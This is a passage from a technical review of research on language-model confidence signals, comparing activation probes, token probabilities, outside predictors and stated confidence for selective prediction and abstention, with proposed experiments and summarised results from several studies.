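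The test would use 2,000 questions from subjects in the training data and 2,000 from subjects left out of it, such as medicine and law. Every question would appear in both an open-ended form and a multiple-choice form with four options. The open-ended form matters most for the comparison with the oracle, because the multiple-choice form limits how high AUROC can go. All versions would first have to answer every question, to establish full-coverage accuracy, and would then take the test again with permission to abstain.

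Marking needs as much care as training, as Cacioli's withdrawn finding shows. The same judge should mark every version's answers without knowing which version wrote them, and people should check a sample of its decisions. For *Grounded or Guessing?*, people re-marked 350 answers, half accepted by the judge and half rejected, without seeing its verdicts. This comparison would need a sample large enough to estimate the judge's error rate separately for each version, because a difference in error rates can create a false difference in AUROC.

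The main result would be a full risk-coverage curve for each version and score, plotted next to the oracle curve for that version's accuracy. The researchers would get confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping all versions' answers to each question together, and recomputing the whole curve. With 2,000 questions and 60% accuracy, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 is about ±0.02. At 10% coverage, the selective risk is computed from only 200 answers, so the interval for a risk of 5% is about ±3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues note that AURC computed from a finite sample has a slight bias, which disappears as the sample grows. The versions should therefore be tested on the same number of questions.

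In an invented example, the accuracy control gets 60% right with an AUROC of 0.78, and the built-in version gets 64% right with an AUROC of 0.80. AUGRC improves from 0.133 to 0.111. If only accuracy had changed, it would have improved to 0.115. About four fifths of the improvement therefore comes from better answers and a fifth from better ranking. Reporting only the total improvement would overstate the contribution of the confidence signal.

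The researchers would also choose a threshold that gives 5% selective risk on the familiar subjects and apply it unchanged to the unfamiliar ones. Even if the signal's AUROC stayed the same on the unfamiliar subjects, the error rate among answered questions could rise far above the 5% the user agreed to.

To test whether the built-in version acts on its signal, the researchers would have it write its confidence before deciding whether to answer, then replace that number with the one it wrote for another question. If its decisions to abstain change with the number, the model is using what it wrote. If they don't, it may still rely on an internal form of the signal, so they would repeat the swap on the activations. They should take the vector for that test from questions where the model can't abstain, to avoid the ambiguity in Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment.

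Before seeing any results, the researchers should also decide how small a difference counts as none. To deny a claim, they have to show that the effect is absent or negligible, and a nonsignificant result doesn't show that. The whole interval has to lie within a narrow margin of zero, perhaps 0.02 in AUROC. For the last claim, they also need to define "near-ideal", which could be at least 90% of the oracle's coverage at 5% selective risk. If the model is 60% accurate, the oracle can answer 63% of the questions at that risk, so the system would have to answer 57%.

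| Claim about the signal | Result that would support denying it | Result that would refute the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Larger and larger readouts, fitted to more and more marked answers, stay within the margin of chance on new questions. | A readout of the activations clearly beats chance on new questions, including within single subjects. |
| Additional | Adding the internal signal to a predictor that already has the text, token probabilities, sample agreement and stated confidence improves AUROC by less than the margin. | The addition clearly improves AUROC on new questions, with the same labels for both predictors. |
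| Used | Swapping the signal between questions leaves abstention unchanged, both in the text and in the activations, although the swap demonstrably changes the signal. | Abstention follows the swapped signal, and a swap of equal size in an unrelated direction has no such effect. |
| Sufficient | The best available score stays well short of 90% of the oracle's coverage, and more labels, larger readouts and newer models stop narrowing the difference. | A system reaches 90% of the oracle's coverage at 5% risk on open-ended questions, in unfamiliar subjects as well as familiar ones. |

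## Whether a model's internals reveal more than its outputs or an outside observer do

A confidence signal read from a model's activations can rank answers well without giving a developer any new information. The token probabilities may already contain the same information. Or another model may predict the errors equally well from the question and the answer, in which case the signal isn't self-monitoring. Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study points towards the first possibility, since their best probe predicted Gemma's correctness slightly worse than Gemma's calibrated confidence did.

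### What the text leaves out

Most people who use a language model see only its text. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that nobody can verify a model's honesty from text alone, because fluent fabrications look just like facts. They want providers to also export data from the model's computation, mainly the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

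They support this with two theorems. The first concerns a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A model whose reply depends only on the question must behave the same way in both cases, so its probability of replying correctly can't exceed one half in both.

The proof is valid, but it concerns what the model receives, not what an observer sees. Its assumptions also make the entropy depend only on the question, so the entropy is the same in both worlds and exporting it wouldn't help tell them apart. The theorem also assumes the same model in both worlds, but a model trained in the world where the study exists might have read about it.

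The second theorem says that if a supervisor lacks the resources to check a plausible answer during training, it gives that answer the same reward whether it is true or false, so the model can't learn from the reward to give the answer only when it is true. The theorem assumes that nothing the model learns from checkable answers carries over to uncheckable ones. Steyvers and colleagues' training relied on such a carry-over, and it worked on new questions of the same kinds.

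The experiment is more useful than the theorems. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered 200 questions. Half the questions had verifiable answers, and half asked about things like invented people and future events, where the right response was to abstain. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757, while no text feature, such as length or hedging, exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance.

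Mason and Anand then supposed that someone could check a fixed share of the responses and replace any fabrication with an abstention. The table's random and perfect columns are calculated from the 75.8% accuracy before any checking, assuming that every error checked is fixed.

| Share checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
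| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 100% |

Entropy beats length by 2.5 to 3.9 points, but length is a weak baseline. A second language model reading the answers would have been a stronger one. The scoring may also overstate how well entropy performs. At 75.8% accuracy, the models must have correctly abstained on at least half of the unanswerable questions. Mason and Anand note that refusals tend to have low entropy, so entropy may partly be detecting refusals, which are already visible in the text. Refusals could also help explain why stated confidence was inverted, if models that correctly declined to answer then reported low confidence.

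Entropy failed to detect invented citations. The models had lower entropy when inventing references than when recalling real ones, so the signal flagged the real ones more. Entropy is also a property of the output distribution, so even if it had worked well, it would have shown only that token probabilities reveal more than the text does. Whether the activations reveal more than the probabilities would remain an open question.

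### What remains after controlling for output confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studies this question. Its probe predicts the next-token loss, the quantity that training minimises, on single tokens of Wikipedia text, rather than whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.11 if that token comes next, but 3.9 if the next token is one the model gave a probability of 0.02. The top probability is 0.9 in both cases, so a probe that can tell such cases apart is using information that the top probability doesn't show.

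Carmichael controls for confidence twice. First, a linear regression predicts each token's loss from the top probability and the size (norm) of the activation vector, and the probe learns to predict whether the actual loss is above or below that prediction. Second, the evaluation converts the probe's score, the loss and the two control variables to ranks, removes what the controls explain from both the score and the loss, and correlates what is left. The resulting partial correlation is zero if the probe adds nothing to the controls.

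In GPT-2, these controls reduce the correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the controls remove 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. Most of the signal in such a probe is therefore output confidence. Many studies that report a high AUROC for a correctness probe do not control for output confidence.

The remaining 40% isn't all independent of the output either. The top probability is only one summary of the output distribution, and adding the entropy as a further control shrinks the correlation again:

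| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Top probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Carmichael treats a value of 0.15 or less as too weak to count as a signal. With entropy included, Qwen 2.5 7B falls below that line, although the study classes it among the models that keep the signal. (The line was set for the two-control version, so this is only a rough comparison.)

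A separate check trains a small neural network to predict the loss from the model's final layer, and controls for its predictions too. The remaining correlation is 0.140 for GPT-2 and 0.137 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Carmichael concludes that output-side readouts can't recover the residual. But for Qwen, controlling for entropy removed more of the correlation than controlling for the network's predictions did. Since entropy is itself computed from the final layer, the network must have missed something simple and can't serve as a full control for the output. The middle layers probably contain some information that the output doesn't show, but less than the study's headline suggests.

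### Similar size, different signal

The remaining signal varies a lot between models of similar size. With the standard two controls, it is 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads, but the signal is 0.313 in Mistral and 0.093 in Llama. In the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, the signal is 0.286.

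Carmichael matched these pairs only on size or shape and does not report matching them on accuracy. The comparisons are weak by the previous section's standards because the models also differ in their training data and recipes.

The measure records what the activations add to the output, so the low Llama values show that a probe has less to add for Llama than for Qwen. They don't show that Llama's errors are harder to detect. If a model's token probabilities already contained everything that anyone could learn about its errors, the value would be zero, yet selective prediction with those probabilities would work as well as it could.

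Pythia, a family of open models trained on nearly the same data with nearly the same recipe, allows a better comparison. The three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with values near 0.10, while the six other model shapes ended between 0.21 and 0.38. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so it is unclear which matters, if either does.

Carmichael then followed two of these models through training. Both had a clear signal at the first checkpoint, 0.315 in the 1B model and 0.297 in the 1.4B model, but lost it midway. The 1B model recovered to 0.246 by the end, while the 1.4B model finished at 0.106, even though it had become the better predictor of text. Carmichael takes this to mean that training erased a signal the larger model once had.

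The checkpoints also make it possible to compare the two models when they were about equally good at predicting text, which is the closest thing to a capability match in the study. Lower perplexity means better prediction:

| Perplexity, 1B | Perplexity, 1.4B | Signal, 1B | Signal, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.0 | 40.3 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 25.1 | 25.4 | 0.252 | 0.123 |
| 22.9 | 22.5 | 0.257 | 0.113 |
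| 20.6 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 0.214 |

At two of the four points the 1B model has about twice the signal, and at the other two the models are close. The 1.4B model's signal recovered to 0.214 at one late checkpoint and then fell again. So equal capability doesn't guarantee an equal signal, but the signal swings so much during training that a single checkpoint is weak evidence that an architecture has lost it. Carmichael suggests that developers could design training to preserve such signals, which would be a form of building them in, but the study doesn't test this.

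### Errors that only the probe flags

The probe is useful for selective prediction if it finds wrong answers that the model's confidence misses. Carmichael tested this with a probe trained only on Wikipedia text, using three instruction-tuned models and three question-answering tasks: SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The probe's score and the model's confidence were each averaged over the answer's tokens, and each was used to flag the most doubtful 20% of questions. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. In the other two, both with the small model Phi-3 Mini, the figures were 6.6% and 4.1%.

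A probe that flagged a random fifth of questions would also catch some errors that confidence missed. If confidence catches 35% of errors, the random probe would catch a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael gives the same figure for random flagging in GPT-2's language modelling, where the real probe reached 14.9%.

The study has no such baseline for the question-answering tasks, but it can be bounded in at least one case. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of the MedQA questions wrong. Confidence flagged 20% of the questions, so it caught at most half of the errors, and at least a fifth if it did no worse than chance. A random probe would then have an exclusive catch of 10% to 16%. The actual probe's exclusive catch was 13.4%, the highest of the nine but within that range, so the result is not evidence that the probe adds anything on that task.

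The comparison also favours the probe because using both flags means withholding up to 40% of the answers, and confidence alone would catch more errors too if it could flag that many. At equal flag rates, confidence was always more precise than the probe.

A second signal would be most useful for catching falsehoods that a model states confidently. Among the confidently wrong answers on TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56 in the three models. Carmichael accepts this as a limit of the method, which detects failures of token prediction but not falsehoods the model has learned and repeats fluently.

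### New tasks and further training

A probe trained on right and wrong answers might do better than one trained on token losses, at least on the kind of question it learned from. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a dispute about what such probes detect. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model sometimes encodes the right answer in its activations but writes a wrong one. Seo and colleagues (2025) replied that much of a probe's accuracy comes from superficial patterns in the questions. Chi and colleagues (2025) found that when a model hallucinates because it has retrieved false knowledge, its activations look the same as when it is right.

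If Seo and colleagues are correct, probes should do worse when the questions change, and they often do. Ghasemabadi and Niu's correctness head kept only a fraction of its advantage on exam questions it hadn't trained on. Kumaran and colleagues found different directions for successful self-correction on different tasks.

Carmichael's token-level probe transfers somewhat better. It kept 45% to 75% of its partial correlation across seven models when moved from Wikipedia to ordinary web text. Oddly, probes trained on the web text found almost nothing in six of the seven. The GPT-2 probe scored 0.539 when moved to Python code, much higher than its 0.288 on Wikipedia. Carmichael suggests that it detects how predictable the structure is, such as where a bracket has to close. Such a signal can transfer well between kinds of text without indicating much about whether a fact is right.

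The best transfer result comes from a trained language model, not a probe. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict from a question and a model's answer whether the answer was correct. On a dataset it hadn't trained on, the fine-tuned model ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that dataset, but its probabilities needed recalibrating on 5% of the new data. A developer could therefore reuse the ranking but would have to set a new threshold.

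Further training of the model itself is another kind of change. The overconfidence that Xie and colleagues found after reinforcement learning and preference training needn't affect how well confidence ranks the answers. Carmichael compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no loss of the probe's partial correlation:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.312 |
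| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.339 |

A rise in this measure could mean that the activations gained information or that the output lost some, so the large jump in the smallest Qwen model is ambiguous. Mason and Anand report that stated confidence was inverted in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, which would mean that instruction tuning did not cause the inversion. Training by Steyvers and colleagues in 2025 improved how well stated confidence ranked answers, so the effect of training depends on what it rewards. Settling whether ordinary post-training weakens the signal would require measuring the AUROC of token probabilities on the same factual questions before and after each stage.

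### Whether another model predicts the errors as well

Even if a probe finds information that the output doesn't show, that information might be about the question, such as how obscure its subject is, and any competent model could supply it. Mason and Anand found that their four models' entropies on the same questions had a correlation of 0.76, and concluded that the signal depends more on the question than on the model. If so, another model's entropy might work nearly as well as the model's own.

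Xiao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU exam questions were correct. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did. Qwen also answers more of the questions correctly, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that knowledge matters more than having written the answer.

To remove that advantage, they hid the answers and asked only whether Llama would get each question right. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They read this as a sign that Llama has no private knowledge of its own ability. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always said "correct" would have done just as well. These accuracies therefore can't show whether Llama or Qwen has better information about Llama's ability. AUROC would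 be a fairer test.

Their result for a shared predictor is stronger. Qwen3-8B, trained on the marked answers of eight models, judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890 and those of the larger Gemma 3 27B with 0.865. Versions trained only on answers from the model they were judging reached 0.857 and 0.811. At a selective risk of 5%, the shared predictor also allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence did. That last comparison favors the predictor, because Llama had no training on marked answers, but another confidence signal would still have to outperform the predictor for a developer to have reason to choose it.

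Ashuach and colleagues compared probes on activations rather than comparing whole models. They took activations from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B at the end of the question, before any answer. One probe predicted a model's correctness from that model's own activations, and others predicted it from another model's activations for the same question. On three factual datasets, the outside probes did about as well as the model's own probe for two of the three models. On two maths datasets, they did as well for all three.

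Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these averages hide a difference. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that Gemma knows an answer are also good signs that Llama does. When the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations gave better predictions, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. There was still no advantage in maths. They attribute the advantage on factual questions to recall, which depends on what a particular model has stored. The advantage also grows through the layers, as expected if the model is retrieving facts from memory.

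However, testing only on disagreements puts the outsider at a disadvantage. A probe trained on Gemma's activations to predict Llama's success learns to rely on signs that Gemma knows the answer. When the two models disagree, those signs always point the wrong way. Part of the 5% therefore comes from the outsider being misled, not from better information in Llama. The activations must still contain something specific to each model, because if they reflected only general difficulty, they would neither mislead the outsider nor favour the insider. But disagreements make up only a fifth of the factual questions, so the advantage nearly disappears over a normal mixture.

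These probes also use only the question. A signal that forms while the model is answering could be less accessible to an outside observer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. For answers that had stated no result within their first 48 tokens, a probe on the activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. The difference is clear, although the test included only 45 wrong answers. A fine-tuned language model made better predictions than the simple classifier from the same text, and the paper acknowledges that across questions the activations don't outperform every predictor of this kind. The activations still carried some signal in comparisons between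 two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty can't help the prediction.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The most cited evidence for privileged access comes from a different task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether a reply would be an even number or what its second character would be. They fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained another model on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More examples hardly improved the outside model's accuracy, which levelled off at 35.2%.

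GPT-4o's predictions also changed when its behaviour did. After further fine-tuning altered its answers, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, although it had never trained on questions about its new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues think the models simulate their own answer and then read a property from it. The models' failures fit this explanation. They couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The earlier preprint, *Looking Inward* (2024), also reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their own answers.

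A model that predicts its own answers better than an outside observer does won't necessarily be better at detecting its own errors. Predicting an answer depends only on how the model behaves, but detecting an error also depends on the facts. For example, a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia can simulate its answer and correctly predict that it will begin with S, but this provides no evidence that the answer is wrong. A second model that gives the right answer, Canberra, can identify the error even if it couldn't have predicted the first model's answer.

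The fine-tuned models also predicted fairly well how often they would give each possible answer, although they had trained only on their most likely ones. A model with that ability could help predict its own errors by estimating how much its samples would agree, without generating them. This would take less computation than semantic entropy but would also miss mistakes the model makes every time. On error prediction itself, Binder and colleagues cite a similar cross-model test from 2022, in which Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that a model is better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model trained on the same data. Xiao and colleagues' later results are evidence against this.

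Even a model's advantage in predicting itself may depend on how different the outside model is. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and which word should come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. If a model has access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of another model with nearly identical knowledge, but the researchers found no such advantage. However, these models had not been trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before such training.

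Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two other kinds of evidence, including the neurofeedback experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. A simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, labelled the sentences at least as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels that defined the direction, so that it no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The experiment is therefore no longer evidence of privileged access, but these results don't prove that such access is absent, because a model may be able to report a direction for confidence even if it can't report an arbitrary one.

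The second kind of evidence comes from experiments that add a concept's vector to a model's activations and test whether the model detects the change. Lindsey (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models sometimes do. Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. They also tested both models with unaltered activations and a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. Both models often classified this as tampering with their activations. Even when "textual manipulation" was an available answer, they failed to distinguish the prompt from a change to their activations, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

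Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on something that the input alone doesn't provide, and the model must represent its own states as states. They give the example of a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large. The rule could be very accurate without representing anything about itself. A rule like this would be good enough for selective prediction if it ranked right answers above wrong ones.

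The first condition matters more here, but like usable information, it must limit the observer's computing power. Otherwise, anyone could work out the activations from the input and the weights. Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a self-report should be more reliable than any process a third party could use that requires no more computation. By that standard, a small correctness head can have an advantage even when an 8-billion-parameter outside judge ranks the answers equally well, because the head reuses activations the model has already computed.

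## Whether models turn their confidence into the right decision

A model can rank its answers well by confidence and still choose badly which ones to give. It may answer far too often given the stakes, or base the decision on something other than its confidence. How close it comes to ideal selective prediction therefore depends on both its confidence signal and its rule for deciding when to answer.

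### The optimal rule for abstaining

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −λ, and an abstention 0. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score for giving the answer is

c − (1 − c)λ

This is more than the 0 it gets for abstaining when c(1 + λ) is greater than λ, so the model should answer when

c > λ / (1 + λ)

The table applies this rule to the earlier ten-question example, in which the model got seven questions right.

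| Penalty λ | Threshold | Score for answering everything | Score with the threshold | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −20 | 3 | 7 |

The confidence scores are the same in every row. At λ = 9, ignoring them reduces performance by 23 points, while their imperfect ordering reduces it by only 4.

The rule compares confidence with a fixed number, so calibration matters here. If we halve every score in the example, none reaches 0.5, the threshold at λ = 1, so the system abstains on every question and scores 0 instead of 5.

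### When the prompt states the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). The prompt stated the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0 and 100, and asked for a numerical confidence.

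Raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changed how often the models abstained. At λ = 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, but the models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence didn't change either, and it shouldn't have, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

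Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal rule to the model's stated confidence, outside the model. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that is always wrong scores close to −1 and one that always abstains scores 0.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Model's own decisions | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
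| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The external threshold removed more than half of the loss for nine of the ten models and 40% for the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but every model would have done at least as well by abstaining on every question. At these penalties, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, so its improvement probably came more from abstaining often than from choosing well which questions to answer. Qwen3-Next, the most confident model in the table, still lost the most.

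Overconfidence also explains much of the original loss. If GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had been accurate, its decisions would have lost only 0.06 relative to the optimal rule. Wang and colleagues say the models have useful confidence but fail to act on it. On this benchmark, though, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average.

The prompts may also have discouraged abstention. Every version told the model to provide its best answer, including the one that told it to abstain when it wasn't confident enough. A model that keeps answering may be following the instruction to answer, which is clearer.

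### Rewarding abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a positive reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses β and an abstention scores γ, the same reasoning says to answer when the probability of being right is above (β + γ)/(1 + β). Their main prompt used β = 1 and γ = 0.4, which puts the threshold at 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence number and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

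Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it give a best guess. This let them measure its accuracy across all questions, which most abstention benchmarks leave out. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong. An oracle that answered the same share, starting with the questions the model gets right, would have got about 20% wrong. The model abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Treated as a two-valued confidence score, its decisions to answer or abstain have an AUROC of 0.72.

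At the same coverage, thresholding GPT-5 mini's stated confidence gave 32.3% wrong answers, slightly better than the model's own decisions under the new prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the models' own decisions did better. Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable effects, cutting coverage to 29% for GPT-5 mini and to 0.2% for Llama.

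Of everything in the prompt, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on selective answering, much stronger than the penalty for errors. The optimal rule predicts some of this difference. Starting from a penalty of β = 1 and a reward of γ = 0.4, a small increase in the reward should raise the threshold more than three times as much as an equal increase in the penalty. However, this weaker effect of the penalty can't explain the results of Wang and colleagues, because raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should move the threshold from 50% to 99%.

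### More abstention without following the threshold

A model that abstains more under a stated rule may be reacting to the rule's wording rather than its number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in 12 checkpoints from successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a threshold t and awarded 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 0.75 is equivalent to λ = 3.

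In one condition, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of t = 0.75, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

Decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model with fixed beliefs that follows the rule wouldn't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, checkpoints did this on up to 40% of questions.

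Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain the failure. Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Some checkpoints' decisions depended about as much on their own confidence estimate as on the probability they were given, so the test doesn't fully remove its effect. Two larger models responded more, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

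These are fairly small models. The larger ones that Kumaran and colleagues tested abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, although none followed it exactly. According to Moon, four frontier models in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues also abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored better by abstaining on everything.

Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using P(True) as the confidence score after recalibrating it on graded answers to questions from the same datasets. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line. Scores in the table are per question, relative to always abstaining.

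| Threshold t | Coverage, own decisions | Coverage, external threshold | Score, own decisions | Score, external threshold | Score, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold achieved 39% of the gain possible with perfect selection, mostly by answering more questions. It achieved 10% at t = 0.75 and about 2% at t = 0.9. A better decision rule therefore helps most when the penalty for errors is light. When the penalty is heavy, the system needs a signal that can identify a large set of almost certainly correct answers, and P(True) didn't provide one.

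The external threshold also needs suitable labels. When Moon recalibrated on trivia questions and applied the result to PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, 100 marked answers were too few to beat always abstaining at t = 0.75, but 200 gave a small gain.

To test whether training could build the rule into the model, Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the stated threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in the training data. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt also raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to about 93%.

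Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less often as the threshold t rose, as it should, but the instruction to keep replies short still cancelled its tendency to abstain. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored better than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training. That result comes from a single training run, so the difference between the two models may not be reliable.

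### Choosing between oneself and a teammate

All of these tests give the rule in words, and most also require a confidence number. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses neither, relying instead on a game adapted from research on animals. In the delegate game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. Ackerman first shows the model 50 practice questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so it can estimate how good the teammate is.

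The model should delegate a question whenever its own chance of answering correctly is below the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate gets 60% of questions right regardless of subject, the threshold is 60%.

Ackerman gave 17 models scientific reasoning and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer form, and let them either answer each question or delegate it to a teammate. Each model had already answered the same questions without the option to delegate. Almost all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, but they were much worse at choosing which questions to delegate. After controlling for surface features, the correlation between being right in the earlier test and choosing to answer was at most 0.3.

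An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found a maximum score of 0.32 without those controls. For a model that gets half the questions right and delegates half, a score of 0.32 means keeping 66% of the questions it can answer and 34% of those it can't.

Whether a model answers correctly is a noisy measure of its confidence, because models sometimes guess right. Ackerman therefore also measured how delegation correlated with how widely a model spread its probability over the answer options. The correlation reached almost 0.5 in the best model. Models may use their confidence more consistently than their results suggest, but that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

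Surface cues could explain part of even these modest correlations. Ackerman controlled for topic, type of answer, question length, the share of characters that aren't letters, human difficulty ratings where available, and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's confidence did. A model could still be reacting to a cue outside this list, such as an unfamiliar name.

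Relying on cues is a problem for selective prediction only when the cues mislead, as nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation did here. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them.

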